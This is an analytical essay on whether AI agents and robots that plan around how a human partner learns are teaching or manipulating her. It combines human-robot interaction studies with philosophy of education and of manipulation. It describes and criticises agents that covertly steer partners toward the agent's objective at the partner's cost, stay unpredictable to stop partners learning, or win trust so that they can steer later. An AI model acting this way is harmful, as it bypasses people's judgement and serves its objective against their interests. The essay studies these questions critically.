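# Teaching and manipulating a human partner: when an AI agent may steer how someone learns

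## How an artificial partner changes what a person learns

Robots and other AI systems increasingly interact with the same person repeatedly. A factory arm hands parts to one mechanic all week, a driverless car merges past the same commuters every morning, and a game program plays the same person every night. People learn from these encounters. They form expectations about what the machine will do, develop habits for dealing with it, and sometimes change what they want from the task. A machine with a model of how people learn can choose its actions partly to cause these changes. This can be teaching or manipulation, and the two are hard to tell apart because the same planning method can produce either.

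The *agent* is the AI system or robot, and the *partner* is the person who works, drives or plays alongside or against it. *Adaptation* is a lasting change in the partner's beliefs, skills, habits, strategy or preferences that comes from repeated interaction. *Steering* is choosing actions because of the adaptation they will cause. The term is neutral and applies both to a piano teacher instructing a pupil and to a card sharp setting up a victim.

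### Two learners

The simplest robot helpers infer what their partner prefers and go along with it. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) considered a robot that has information its partner lacks. They modelled the person's choices as depending on what the robot has done so far, so the robot can lead her towards a better way of doing the job as well as follow her. Using the full history would make the calculation unmanageable, so *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) models a person who decides based on only the last few interactions. Her willingness to change is represented by a number between 0 and 1, called her "adaptability". *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) illustrates this with a person and a robot who start to turn a table in opposite directions. A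 person with adaptability 1 almost surely switches to the robot's direction at the next step, and a person with adaptability 0 never does.

The robot cannot observe this number, so it has to test how the user responds. In one set-up that Nikolaidis and colleagues describe, a user pushes a joystick to send an assistive arm towards the bottle on the left, while the robot's goal is the one on the right. The arm first moves straight ahead. If the user changes her input to follow it, the arm leads her to the right-hand bottle. If she keeps pushing left, the arm gives way to keep her trust. Teams did better with this robot than with one that always deferred to the user, and users reported similar trust in both. A robot that always ignored the user scored highest on the task by definition, because its own goal set the standard, but users trusted it less.

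People also learn how a robot behaves. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 45 people online and 10 people at a driving simulator share the road with an autonomous car. They rewarded the car for slowing the human driver down without a crash, and it planned as if drivers always react to a given manoeuvre in the same way. Each person met the car 12 times on each of three roads: a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. At first drivers gave way. By the end, the simulator drivers made more progress on all three roads, and the online participants passed the car more often except at the roundabout, where they had hardly yielded to begin with. Better car control probably does not explain the change, because the simulator drivers had practised without other cars until they reached expert scores. They had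 learned what the autonomous car does, and its influence on them faded within a dozen meetings on each road.

### Planning over the partner's learning

An agent that takes this learning into account needs one addition to an ordinary planner. Planners usually work with a description of the physical world, the *state*, and a rule for how actions change it. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, put the partner's *internal model* into the state as well, meaning whatever she currently believes or wants about the task and acts on. It might be her estimate of how sluggishly a robot arm responds, or the shelf she means to put a box on. In simplified form the agent looks for the way of acting that will

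maximise E[ Σₜ r(xₜ, θₜ, aₜ) ], where θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, oₜ)

Here x is the physical situation, θ the partner's internal model and a the agent's action at step t. The reward r is what the agent earns at that step. The agent's *objective*, which its designers built or trained it to maximise, is the expected total reward. The rule f describes how the partner learns, with her next internal model depending on her present one and on what she observes, o. Since the agent's actions affect what she observes, they also affect, through f, what she later believes, wants and does. If some change in θ leads to higher total reward, the best plan brings that change about, just as it would bring about a useful change in x.

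Nobody has to write "change the person's mind" into the objective for this to happen. In one set of simulations by Tian and colleagues, a person guides a robot arm to put an object into one of three trays and does not notice that only one has room. The robot's sensors do detect this. Its objective rewards a finished task and penalises interference with the person's commands, and contains nothing about her goals. A planner equipped with a model of her learning pushed back hard in the early steps, the simulated person changed her target, and after that she needed less help. A planner that took her goal as fixed pushed too weakly to change anything and eventually just executed her commands. These were simulated people, and the designers assumed that the robot knew best. (The same work includes a study in which real people learned to control an arm that exaggerated its own faults.)

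An agent can also learn such behaviour by trial and error. In *RILI*, Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) trained a robot to maximise its total reward over a series of encounters, and they note that this goal implicitly encourages the robot to influence what its partner does next time. Eighteen participants built towers from four coloured blocks that the robot slid across a table. The robot's reward was higher the closer a tower came to one particular order, which the participants weren't told. Within 35 rounds, the robot had learned to space the blocks so that people mostly built towers in that order. This is weak evidence of adaptation, because the experimenters had assigned the participants rules for stacking, such as working from the top down, and the robot mainly learned to exploit those rules. It does show that an agent can steer a partner who doesn't know its aim. The approach also extends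 to opponents. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot, as teammate or opponent, chooses actions that lead a person into situations where her behaviour reveals her goal.

### Ten rounds on two routes

Suppose an agent and its partner each choose route A or route B, ten times in a row, without talking to each other. Each earns 5 if both choose A, 8 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. The partner is used to choosing A, but she switches to B for good after the agent has chosen B twice.

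An agent that treats her habit as fixed will take A every time, and they each end up with 50. An agent that plans for her to adapt takes B from the start. It earns nothing in the first two rounds, then 8 in each of the remaining eight, for a total of 64, and so does she. The agent steers her by choosing B in those first two rounds. It gives up the 5 it would have earned from A each time, which is worthwhile only because her behaviour changes.

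The longer the relationship, the more the agent can gain from changing its partner's habit. Over five rounds, insisting would yield 24 and going along would yield 25, so the agent would leave her habit alone. Over six rounds, insisting would yield 32 and going along 30. The choice also depends on how likely she is to switch. If she might never switch, the agent can find out only by insisting a third time, after which it can return to A for seven rounds and collect 35. Trying is then worthwhile if the probability that she will switch is greater than 15 in 29, a little over one half.

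Now change one number. Matching on B still pays the agent 8 but pays the partner only 4.

| | Both stay on A | Agent insists on B |
|---|---|---|
| B pays each of them 8 | agent 50, partner 50 | agent 64, partner 64 |
| B pays the agent 8, the partner 4 | agent 50, partner 50 | agent 64, partner 32 |

The agent compares 64 with 50, as before, and insists on B. The partner now loses 18 points instead of gaining 14. She can sensibly switch to B without being confused or weak-willed, because against an agent that keeps choosing B, a match is worth 4 to her and a mismatch is worth nothing. She loses because the agent has made A worthless to her. The change would benefit her only if B gave her more than 6.25 points a round, and the agent's calculation does not include that threshold.

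An agent whose objective was the sum of both totals would still insist on B in the original game, where B yields 128 and A yields 100, but would stay on A in the altered game, where B yields only 96. This fix depends on knowing what each route is worth to her. It is less reliable when her preferences are part of the internal model, because the agent can then also raise the sum by getting her to like B.

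The engineering definition of influence has the same gap. Sagheb and colleagues count a robot's behaviour as influential if it earns the robot more reward than its starting behaviour did and the person acts differently in response. The definition leaves out the person's own reward, so both versions of the route game qualify.

The adaptation that benefits an agent most need not improve what its partner knows, either. Sagheb and colleagues wanted to stop people from learning to work around a small drone, so they rewarded the drone for keeping people uncertain about what it was optimising. The drone switched at random between giving way early and late, and over 25 crossings the 11 participants let it pass more consistently than they did a predictable drone.

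*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent planner that tracks, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a driver sees an autonomous car as assertive or as likely to yield. Thirty people drove through 20 merges in a simulator against each of three versions. When the car was predictable and accommodating, drivers increasingly refused to let it in. A version that aimed purely at influence, and so at staying hard to predict, limited these refusals, but median trust and comfort both fell from 5 to 2 on a seven-point scale. A version that switched between the two modes limited refusals about as well as pure influence, with trust at 3 and comfort at 4. An agent that does better when its partner cannot predict it has a reason to keep her from learning, which is roughly the opposite of a teacher's aim.

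### Influence that nobody can avoid

One might object that this singles out agents for something they cannot avoid. Sagheb and colleagues call it inevitable that a robot's behaviour will influence human decisions. A car that cuts in aggressively may make the drivers around it more defensive, and a car that always yields may make them more aggressive. Every style of driving changes what other people expect. The route game has no neutral move either. An agent that goes along with A for ten rounds reinforces its partner's habit, and she never finds out what reward B would have given. If the agent changes her whatever it does, it might seem that it may as well change her in the way that best serves its objective.

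The same reasoning has been used in the debate over *nudges*, changes in how someone presents a choice that predictably alter behaviour while leaving every option open. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its fatality rate, and even one who gives both must give one first. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. Some defenders of nudging conclude that choosing the presentation deliberately is not manipulative, since the options have to be presented in some way anyway.

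The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) replies with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He takes advantage of the crowding to bump a rival for the job out of the door as it closes, so that the rival will be late. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable does not excuse the shove.

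The objection uses "influence" in two senses. An agent cannot avoid affecting what its partner learns, but it can avoid choosing its actions for that effect. We can use the formula above to test for this by rerunning the planner with the partner's internal model held fixed and checking whether it still picks the same action. In the route game it does not, because insisting on B gains the agent nothing if her habit cannot change. The agent therefore insisted on B because of the effect on her habit.

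The subway case only takes away an excuse; it doesn't make every deliberate bump wrong. Jones could have used the same crush to bump a stranger clear of the closing door, and few people would complain. Nor does a designer avoid responsibility by leaving the partner's learning out of the model. A car that keeps cutting in may make the drivers around it more aggressive whether or not anyone predicted it, and Sagheb and colleagues give this as a reason to model long-term effects. A designer can use such a prediction to rule out harmful plans without also using it to pursue advantageous ones.

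Deliberate steering therefore needs a defence on other grounds. Four criteria bear on whether it is teaching or manipulation.

1. Steering is closer to teaching when it gives the partner something she can assess as a reason, and closer to manipulation when it *bypasses reason*, changing what she does or wants without giving her anything of the kind.
2. It is closer to teaching when the change serves her own interests, and closer to manipulation when it serves the agent's objective, or whoever set that objective, at her expense.
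3. It is easier to defend when she knows about it and has agreed to it than when it is *covert*, an influence she is not aware of and could not easily become aware of.
4. It is easier to defend when she can later undo the change than when it leaves her with a habit, belief or desire she cannot shake off.

The two versions of the route game differ only in whose interests the switch serves. In both, the partner responds to the same pressure, knows equally little about the agent's plan, and can go back to A only by giving up her earnings for as long as the agent holds out.

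## What counts as teaching

By the end of the route game the partner has learned to choose B, but it would be odd to say the agent taught her to. It kept choosing B until A no longer benefited her, and it never showed her why B might be better. Philosophers of education have tried to say what is missing from cases like this. They mostly had schools in mind, where adults also change children in many ways that aren't teaching.

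### Honest reasons

The best-known account of teaching comes from Israel Scheffler, an American philosopher of education. In *The Language of Education* (1960), he held that teaching someone, in the ordinary sense, means giving the student reasons, at least at some points, and letting the student judge them. The teacher must also accept the student's questions and objections. In a later reply to a reviewer, quoted in Bennett's *Teaching as Communication* (1976), Scheffler wrote that "the giving of honest reasons" normally distinguishes teaching from other deliberate ways of changing behaviour.

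The word "honest" matters because a partner can also assess a false reason. Suppose the agent can talk in the version of the route game where the partner loses by switching to B, and it falsely tells her that route A is about to close for repairs. She may assess this reason carefully, but her thinking now serves the agent.

Scheffler set aside the common use of "teaching" for whatever schoolteachers do in their jobs. He also thought that how far a society should rely on teaching in his sense was a moral question, separate from the word's meaning. So we can use his condition to judge whether an agent is teaching, but not whether it ought to be. People don't object, for example, when a smoke alarm gets them out of a building without teaching them anything.

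Some ordinary teaching seems to involve giving very few reasons. A swimming coach spends most of a session calling out "longer" and "elbow up" or moving a swimmer's arm into position, and she may be unable to put much of what she knows into words. She can still meet the condition, because it requires reasons only at some points. If the swimmer asks why her elbow should stay high, the coach can time her over one length with it high and one with it low, which gives the swimmer evidence to judge without an explanation.

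A drill is harder to classify as teaching, since it trains someone to act without weighing reasons. A machine operator practises hitting the emergency stop fifty times so that she won't deliberate when her sleeve catches in the rollers. But she can ask beforehand what the drill is for and get a true answer, and she can object that the button is in the wrong place. She judges the reasons for the drill as a whole, and that seems to be enough for it to count as teaching.

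Very young children can't do even that. Inon (2022), in *Benign Manipulation in Education*, retells a parent's story about a family who lived a mile from the grandparents and used to take a long way home, sometimes 30 or 40 minutes, so that their small son would fall asleep in the car. At two and a half he asked why it was so quick to get to his grandparents' house and took so long to get home. Before that, it would have made little sense to reason with him about sleep. On Scheffler's condition, his parents weren't teaching him anything by driving around, and that seems right. Once he asks, though, he wants a reason, and making one up would be dishonest. Scheffler allowed for this kind of growth, describing how pupils gradually adopt standards of evidence and use them more and more on their own. A teacher therefore owes a pupil more reasons as she becomes able to judge them, and an agent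 that works with a competent adult owes them from the beginning.

### From instruction to threats

Thomas Green, writing in the same period, asked how far different ways of changing people engage the learner's intelligence. He arranged them on a "teaching continuum", which Burtt (2007) describes in *Intention Is Not Enough*. The continuum has one row for beliefs and another for actions. Instruction, Green's term for teaching in the narrow sense, belongs in the row for beliefs.

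| What changes | Engages intelligence | On the edge | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and belief | instruction | indoctrination | propaganda, lying |
| Behaviour and conduct | training | conditioning | intimidation, physical threat |

Suppose a robot arm in a factory works with a mechanic who fits a heavy bracket and a cover, and the arm does better when she fits the bracket first. *Instruction* gives her grounds for a belief. For example, a screen on the arm shows that the cover hides the bracket's bolts, which she can check by looking. *Training* builds a skill that she exercises with judgement. For example, the arm hands her brackets at varying angles and speeds until she can take one cleanly however it arrives.

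The arm could also buzz harshly whenever she reaches for the cover first. After a week she avoids doing so but couldn't say why. This is *conditioning*, which ties a response to a signal without involving her judgement. *Indoctrination* leaves her with a belief that no longer depends on evidence. Suppose the screen keeps repeating that bracket-first is the only safe order, and the arm never lets her see the job done the other way. She goes on believing it even when the factory switches to a model where the order makes no difference.

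The swimming lesson and the emergency drill are both training, and Green's ordering suggests a way to check that they haven't become conditioning. If someone moves the stop button half a metre, an operator who has learned a skill will find it, while one who has only a reflex will hit the place where it used to be.

Burtt observes that people have more trouble noticing that they are being indoctrinated or conditioned than that they are being deceived or threatened. Someone who looks into a lie or a piece of propaganda can discover the foul play behind it, and a person under threat knows that somebody is forcing her. But an indoctrinated person holds her belief for what seem to be good reasons even when she reflects on it, and conditioned behaviour feels natural to the person who has it. An agent that replaced threats with conditioning would move closer to teaching on Green's ordering, even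 though its partner would find the conditioning harder to resist.

The agent in the route game is nearer to the threats, since its partner can see what staying on A costs her.

### What makes it indoctrination

Philosophers have disagreed about whether teaching counts as indoctrination because of its content, its method, the teacher's intention or the result. Content is the weakest candidate, because a teacher can present a religion in a way that leaves pupils free to doubt it. The word "indoctrination" also fits the mechanic's belief about brackets well enough, even though that belief is not a religious or political doctrine. Burtt reports that all the writers he discusses reject content as the test.

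Method alone doesn't distinguish teaching from indoctrination. Repetition and appeals to authority are typical of indoctrination, but parents use both to teach toddlers to stay off the road, and emergency drills are mostly repetition.

The philosopher I. A. Snook defines indoctrination as teaching with the intention that pupils believe something "regardless of the evidence". Burtt argues that a teacher can indoctrinate without this intention. A teacher with strong religious convictions may sincerely think that all possible evidence supports her. She offers what she takes to be good reasons and has no wish to indoctrinate, but she has authority over her pupils and decides what they get to consider, so they end up closed to contrary evidence. Burtt also describes a teacher who fully intends to indoctrinate but is so clumsy that her pupils see through it, which Burtt counts as a failed attempt.

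Green's definition of indoctrination also includes an aim, which is to produce beliefs that people will hold "quite apart from their truth, their explanation, or their foundation in evidence". Burtt reads the definition as mainly about the result, meaning how pupils hold their beliefs and what habits of believing they pick up. Barbara Peterson, whose essay he was answering, objected that we can never be sure a teacher caused such a habit. Burtt replied that we can't know a teacher's intentions any better. His own version doesn't rest on a single belief or lesson, but on whether the teacher's conduct over a long relationship tends to give pupils a standing habit of believing things without regard to evidence. He also keeps "indoctrination" as a criticism, whereas Green thought the word marked a place on the continuum and implied nothing about right or wrong.

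For an agent, the result is the most usable test, because it is unclear whether a planner intends anything in Snook's sense. The simulated robot of Tian and colleagues changed a person's target even though its objective included nothing about her goals, and the designers of such a robot might not intend to influence anyone's beliefs. An agent is more like Burtt's sincere believer, who does harm by controlling what pupils get to consider. If an agent chooses its actions for what its partner will observe, it has the same control over her evidence, whatever anyone intended.

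Peterson's doubt about causes is also easier to answer for an agent than for a schoolteacher. A developer could randomly assign people to the agent or to a version that doesn't steer them, and later show both groups evidence against what they had come to believe. If the people who had worked with the steering agent gave up false beliefs less readily on several subjects, that would be good evidence of indoctrination as Burtt understands it. Since it is reasonable to trust an agent that has been right many times, the experiment would also have to include a period when the agent makes visible mistakes, to see whether people's trust falls.

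### Approval after the fact

Perhaps Scheffler asks for too much. A weaker condition would be that the learner could later understand why someone taught her that way, and endorse it. This condition easily covers small children. For example, the boy in the back seat will probably understand the reason for the long way home, and approve of it, when he has children himself.

But successful indoctrination also produces approval. If the arm convinces the mechanic that bracket-first is the only safe order, she will be grateful to it for insisting on that order. So her later approval counts only if she knows how the arm changed her mind and can check the belief against evidence that the arm didn't select.

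Two old stories that Inon discusses are judged differently under this stricter version. In Rousseau's *Emile*, the boy Emile questions the value of learning astronomy. The next morning his tutor takes him for a walk and deliberately gets them lost in a wood, until they are hot and hungry and the boy is in tears. They are right beside the town, but a small copse hides it. Emile comes to see that astronomy helps people find their way. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes to tell the young citizens that the earth is their mother and sent them up fully made, so that they will defend the land and treat one another as brothers.

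Suppose Emile and the citizen both discover they were tricked. Emile can still check that he can find north by the sun, so he keeps what he learned. The citizen now knows that she wasn't born from the soil, so she loses the reason she took from the myth for looking after the others. She may have better reasons, but she didn't learn them from the myth.

Even Emile's case involves some deception. The tutor pretended to be worried and asked whether the boy thought his tutor was any better off. A pupil who finds this out may remember the astronomy but stop believing the tutor, which is a serious problem when they have years of lessons ahead of them.

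Later approval is therefore a reasonable standard for learners who can't yet judge reasons, but a poor substitute for explaining those reasons to someone who can. The mechanic can follow an explanation about bolts. An agent that skips it because she would eventually agree only avoids the risk that she might disagree.

### Manipulating someone for her own good

Early in his first teaching job, Inon noticed that he had never lied so much in a day. He told pupils he was sure they could do things when he wasn't. He made exams sound more important than he thought they were. He taught that the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees, which is true only on a flat surface. When he told people about his research, they often asked whether all education was a form of manipulation.

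He defines manipulation broadly enough to include deception, trickery and pressure, and calls it *benign* when it is meant to advance the interests of the person being manipulated. He proposes to judge each case by its consequences, its effect on both people's understanding of the situation, and whether it breaches the trust between them. In his view, the label alone does not determine whether an act is right or wrong.

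A teacher who tells a pupil "I am sure you can do this" without being sure may get her to try harder. But if she fails, she may draw the wrong conclusion about herself because he gave her a false idea of how easy the task was. He may also learn less about what she would attempt if he gave her an honest estimate. If she finds out that he says it to everyone, she will have little reason to believe his praise from then on. Learners can easily find this out about an agent that says the same thing to all of them.

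Inon also worries about the search for "what works" in education. He complains that John Hattie's *Visible Learning* (2009), which rates teaching methods by their effect on pupils' achievement, gives no reason to criticise methods that deceive pupils. An agent whose objective is a test score would have the same problem. If false encouragement raises scores, training will favour it, and the objective won't penalise the deception.

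His definition depends on motive, so it excludes some cases that look harmless. In the original route game, the partner ends up better off, but only by luck. The agent would have pressed her just as hard if it had left her worse off, so the pressure hardly counts as benign.

In harder cases, both the motive and the result are good. For example, a student wants to avoid statistics. Her adviser thinks she will regret it and falsely tells her that most of her friends have signed up. She enrols, and two years later she can follow research she couldn't have read before and has several more careers open to her. If manipulation is wrong because it reduces people's control over their lives, it is hard to see what the adviser did wrong, since the student now has more control than she would have had.

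One can object that the lie was still partly wrong, even if its benefit outweighs the wrong. The adviser took a decision away from the student, and having more options later doesn't give it back. If an honest case for statistics would have persuaded her, the lie has no excuse, which would be strange if only the result mattered. The adviser would also owe her an explanation if she found out.

This objection is only that manipulation is wrong to some degree, so a large enough benefit could justify it. The stronger claim is that manipulation is never permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if every influence except coercion and rational persuasion counts as manipulation, this stronger claim makes rational persuasion the only legitimate way to influence anybody. Few people would accept that conclusion.

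The objection is convincing for the student but much less so for the boy in the car, whose parents seem to owe him no apology for the detour. The difference is that the student could have weighed the honest case, and her adviser didn't give her the chance. An agent that can talk would rarely have a better justification than the adviser did, because putting the honest case to an adult takes only a few sentences.

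### Generative AI as a teacher

Generative AI systems, which produce text or images on request, can supply reasons at any time, but this does not necessarily mean they meet Scheffler's condition more easily than a swimming coach does. An explanation can be fluent without being honest, and a pupil who gets a good explanation every evening may still never learn to judge one.

In *Manipulation and Deception in Generative AI-Mediated Education*, Pietarinen and Shi (2026) argue that there are no criteria for telling legitimate uses of generative AI in teaching from manipulative and deceptive ones. They propose three principles. *Moral legitimacy* concerns the point at which an AI system's influence becomes manipulation or deception. *Developmental integrity* requires tools to support a learner's reflection and imagination without replacing them, and *value preservation* protects her ability to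 form and test beliefs for herself. They expect a research programme to produce a classification of influence into nudging, persuasion, manipulation and deception, and a "legitimacy audit" for systems in use. It is too early to say whether the audit would identify any illegitimate uses.

The design constraints they suggest are more concrete. They want a system to give reasons, let people contest what it tells them, and express only as much confidence as it has grounds for. The first two constraints come close to restating Scheffler. The third is stricter than what many people expect of a kind teacher, because it would stop the system from saying "I am sure you can do this" without good grounds for being sure.

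Chen (2025), in *Beyond Tools*, examines how such systems affect the people who use them, including teachers. He argues that generative AI is not a neutral tool, because it changes what teachers notice, question, judge and do out of habit. He would evaluate a system by whether it leaves room for skill in finding things out, keeps people sensitive to what they know and don't know, and builds good intellectual habits instead of dependence. A homework assistant could give honest reasons for every answer and still fail the last test if its pupils stopped trying to answer anything without it. Chen's concern with habit is close to Burtt's, and both require evidence from months of use, which a single conversation can't provide.

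It remains open whether a machine should get the same latitude as a human teacher. Tarsney (2025), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another. He is writing about language models in general, and he worries partly about the scale on which they could deceive. The argument applies fairly well to teaching. A teacher who tells one anxious pupil a comforting untruth usually knows her and will see next week how she took it, whereas a system that has learned to tell the same untruth because it raises scores will tell it to thousands of pupils, including those harmed by it.

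## What counts as manipulation

Tarsney's stricter standards would only help if we could tell when a system is manipulating someone, and philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Most of them place it somewhere between rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, and coercion, which leaves her no acceptable choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. The first is hard enough. (The entry's author, Robert Noggle, has defended two of the rival answers himself.)

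### Reason and secrecy

One common view is that manipulation bypasses reason. The best example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which an unnoticed message makes people want a Coke. The buzzer that conditions the mechanic comes close. But if the account covers only influences like these, it leaves out guilt trips, flattery and exaggeration, which all work through the victim's own thinking. If it covers every influence that isn't rational, it includes some that few people would call manipulative, such as a gruesome smoking warning that tells a smoker nothing new, or an applicant's interview clothes, which give hardly any evidence of what he looks like on other days.

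Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulation can work entirely through good reasons. In one of his cases, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he gives you sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. You had good reason to trust him, and because he was never going to tell the lie, it gave you no reason to distrust him. Yet if you read his journal a year later, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you. Gorin explains this by saying that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good, so they will use a good one when it works best.

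The man had already changed whom you trusted, and he did it for the sake of the lie, so he was arguably manipulating you and not only preparing to. If Gorin is right, Scheffler's condition isn't enough for teaching, since the man gave honest reasons and could have welcomed every question about them. An agent that gives accurate tips for weeks because trusting partners are easier to steer later would be doing much the same.

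On a second view, manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. One of Gorin's cases fits the general idea well. A doctor wants a 90-year-old patient to decline an expensive treatment. Instead of telling her that 90 percent of patients survive it, he tells her that 10 percent don't, and she decides it is too risky. She knows what he said but doesn't realize that his wording changed her mind.

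Manipulation often involves secrecy but doesn't seem to require it. Guilt trips and nagging are the best examples of open manipulation. When a teenager asks for a new phone at every meal, his parents know exactly what he is doing. Some philosophers answer that a manipulator only has to hide his intentions, as Iago does in *Othello* when he poses as a friend, but the teenager doesn't hide those either. Secrecy still matters because people can't weigh or resist an influence they don't know about.

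### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 Noggle proposed that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A false belief falls short, and so does guilt when she has done nothing wrong. Iago is again the model, because he leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello jealous without cause. Anne Barnhill's 2014 version adds that falling short in this way is typically or probably not in the victim's own interest.

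Defenders of this view disagree about whose standards count. Noggle (1996) uses the manipulator's own standards, just as whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Others use objective standards. Only the objective version applies easily to an AI agent, because an agent such as a route planner has no standards of its own for how jealous or guilty someone should feel.

Pressure is the main difficulty for defining manipulation as trickery. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a terrible cook who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. He seems to be manipulating her, even though she may have no false beliefs and her alarm may be entirely appropriate.

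Other philosophers therefore describe manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. In an early example from Faden, Beauchamp and King (1986), a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug, and the patient, who isn't convinced that he needs it, takes it to stay on good terms. The account also fits the cook, but it misses Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello. It also seems too broad if all pressure counts, since an employer who offers a higher salary makes other jobs less attractive, and nobody thinks she has manipulated her staff. Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as only one kind of manipulation. Defining manipulation as *either* trickery or pressure fits more of the examples but doesn't explain why we have a single word for both.

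The route game raises a further problem because its agent pressures its partner by changing what her options are worth, without affecting her judgement. The philosopher Joel Rudinow described a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The officer believes him. The psychiatrist doesn't, but hospital rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man manipulates the officer's mind and the psychiatrist's situation. The partner in the route game is in roughly the psychiatrist's position. Claudia Mills would use the word "manipulation" only for some of the cases that work on a person's mind. The distinction between manipulating minds and manipulating situations is not sharp, however, because dropping a handkerchief also changes someone's surroundings.

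### What they might have in common

In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure under the idea of a *mistake*. Trickery makes someone adopt a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure makes her act against her own better judgement (*akrasia*), like the parent who buys the phone after a week of nagging while still thinking it a bad idea. The cook's wife is harder to fit into this account. If she thinks he means it, eating a bad lunch is probably the right decision, and it is difficult to say what mistake she has made. The partner in the route game makes no mistake in switching to B either.

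According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo, also writing in 2025, holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The second possibility explains why the adviser's lie about the statistics course was manipulative, since the student enrolled because she thought her friends had. Gorin's liar is harder for Renzo to explain, because the victim believes and does sensible things for sensible reasons. Renzo would also need to specify which reasons count, for example those that really apply to someone or those that follow from what she already believes.

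According to Klenk, an influence is manipulative, roughly, if the influencer chose his method without caring whether it *reveals reasons*, meaning whether it helps the other person to see what reasons she has and act on them because she sees them. Emotional displays can reveal reasons, as arguments can. If a method stopped revealing reasons, a persuader would change it, but a manipulator would keep it as long as it worked. This account covers the cook, Iago, Gorin's liar and a cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level because people take what they see first. Klenk first called the attitude negligence or carelessness, but *Rethinking Manipulation* uses "indifference" because the older words suggested someone lazy, and manipulators often plan with great care.

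The account's weakness is that it counts too much as manipulation. A shopkeeper who displays true prices in her window only because they bring in customers would be manipulating passersby. Klenk allows that a marketer who puts up an honest poster can avoid manipulating her readers without caring about their goals. But she still has to care that the poster informs them, and many honest advertisers may not.

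In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. He thinks we call an influence manipulation when it seems fitting to describe it as operating a person like a mechanism. Features that make this description more fitting include exploiting psychological weaknesses, lack of transparency, effects the person doesn't want, and departure from what people expect in the situation. Iago's influence on Othello has nearly all of them. Cohen's view makes sense of borderline cases, but partly by leaving them unsettled. In the version of the route game where the partner loses by switching, the effect is unwanted and the agent's plan is hidden, but the agent exploits no weakness in her thinking. On Cohen's view this is somewhat manipulative, which isn't enough for a designer to decide whether to allow it.

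### Can an agent without intentions manipulate?

Several of these accounts refer to the manipulator's intentions. If manipulation requires humanlike intentions, perhaps only the people who build an agent can manipulate anyone. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post based on a longer paper called "Manipulative Machines", shows the problem with this view. In its example, an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them, and measures interest by viewing time. The algorithm ends up showing propaganda for an insurrection to everyone, including people who find it repulsive but can't look away. The engineer didn't intend this, so it seems wrong to attribute the manipulation to her.

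A definition of manipulation that ignores intention altogether covers too many cases. Suppose Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and it makes him badly want a drink. The stranger has influenced him in a way that bypasses his reason but hasn't manipulated him. The post therefore adds that the behaviour must exist partly because it has this kind of effect. This excludes the stranger, whose looks have nothing to do with their effect on Daniel. The algorithm still counts as manipulative, because it shows people propaganda in order to keep them watching longer than they would rationally choose to.

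Steering meets the added condition by definition, so the only remaining question is whether it bypasses reason. That test has the same problems as the bypassing account, including the case of Gorin's liar.

*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) starts instead from the victim, and argues that a person is manipulated only if an injustice explains their behaviour in the right way. Othello would have the same complaint if Iago turned out to be a robot, but he would not have been manipulated if a bad dream had made him suspect his wife. This account avoids the puzzle about machine minds, but it requires a theory of what an agent's partner is entitled to, which is at least as hard to find as a solution to that puzzle.

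### Selected only for effect

Klenk's original account implies that an agent manipulates people whenever training or planning selects it only for the effect of its influence, even if everything it explains is correct. Suppose a developer trains a tutoring agent only on how many exercises pupils get right a month later. The agent learns to explain clearly because that raises the score, but it would have learned to flash lights if that had raised the score more. Nothing in the training favours revealing reasons for its own sake, so the agent meets Klenk's condition for manipulation.

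Someone who wants to defend such an agent could accept this but deny that it matters. Klenk holds that an act either is manipulation or isn't, but that whether it is wrong depends on the context. He thinks lovers often manipulate each other, and parents their children, without doing anything wrong. On this view, though, we can no longer use the word to tell a good tutor from a bad one.

A second reply uses Klenk's own test. Suppose the exercises are unfamiliar and pupils have to justify their answers. A method that didn't reveal reasons would then score badly, and training would have dropped it, just as a persuader would drop it. But one of Klenk's manipulators also passes this test. She is a politician who doesn't care about protecting the environment but gives voters good arguments for it because these voters respond to good arguments. If the arguments had revealed no reasons, she would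 have tried something else. Klenk still counts her as a manipulator because revealing reasons was never her final aim, so anyone who uses this test to show that the tutor isn't manipulative has to accept the same conclusion about the politician.

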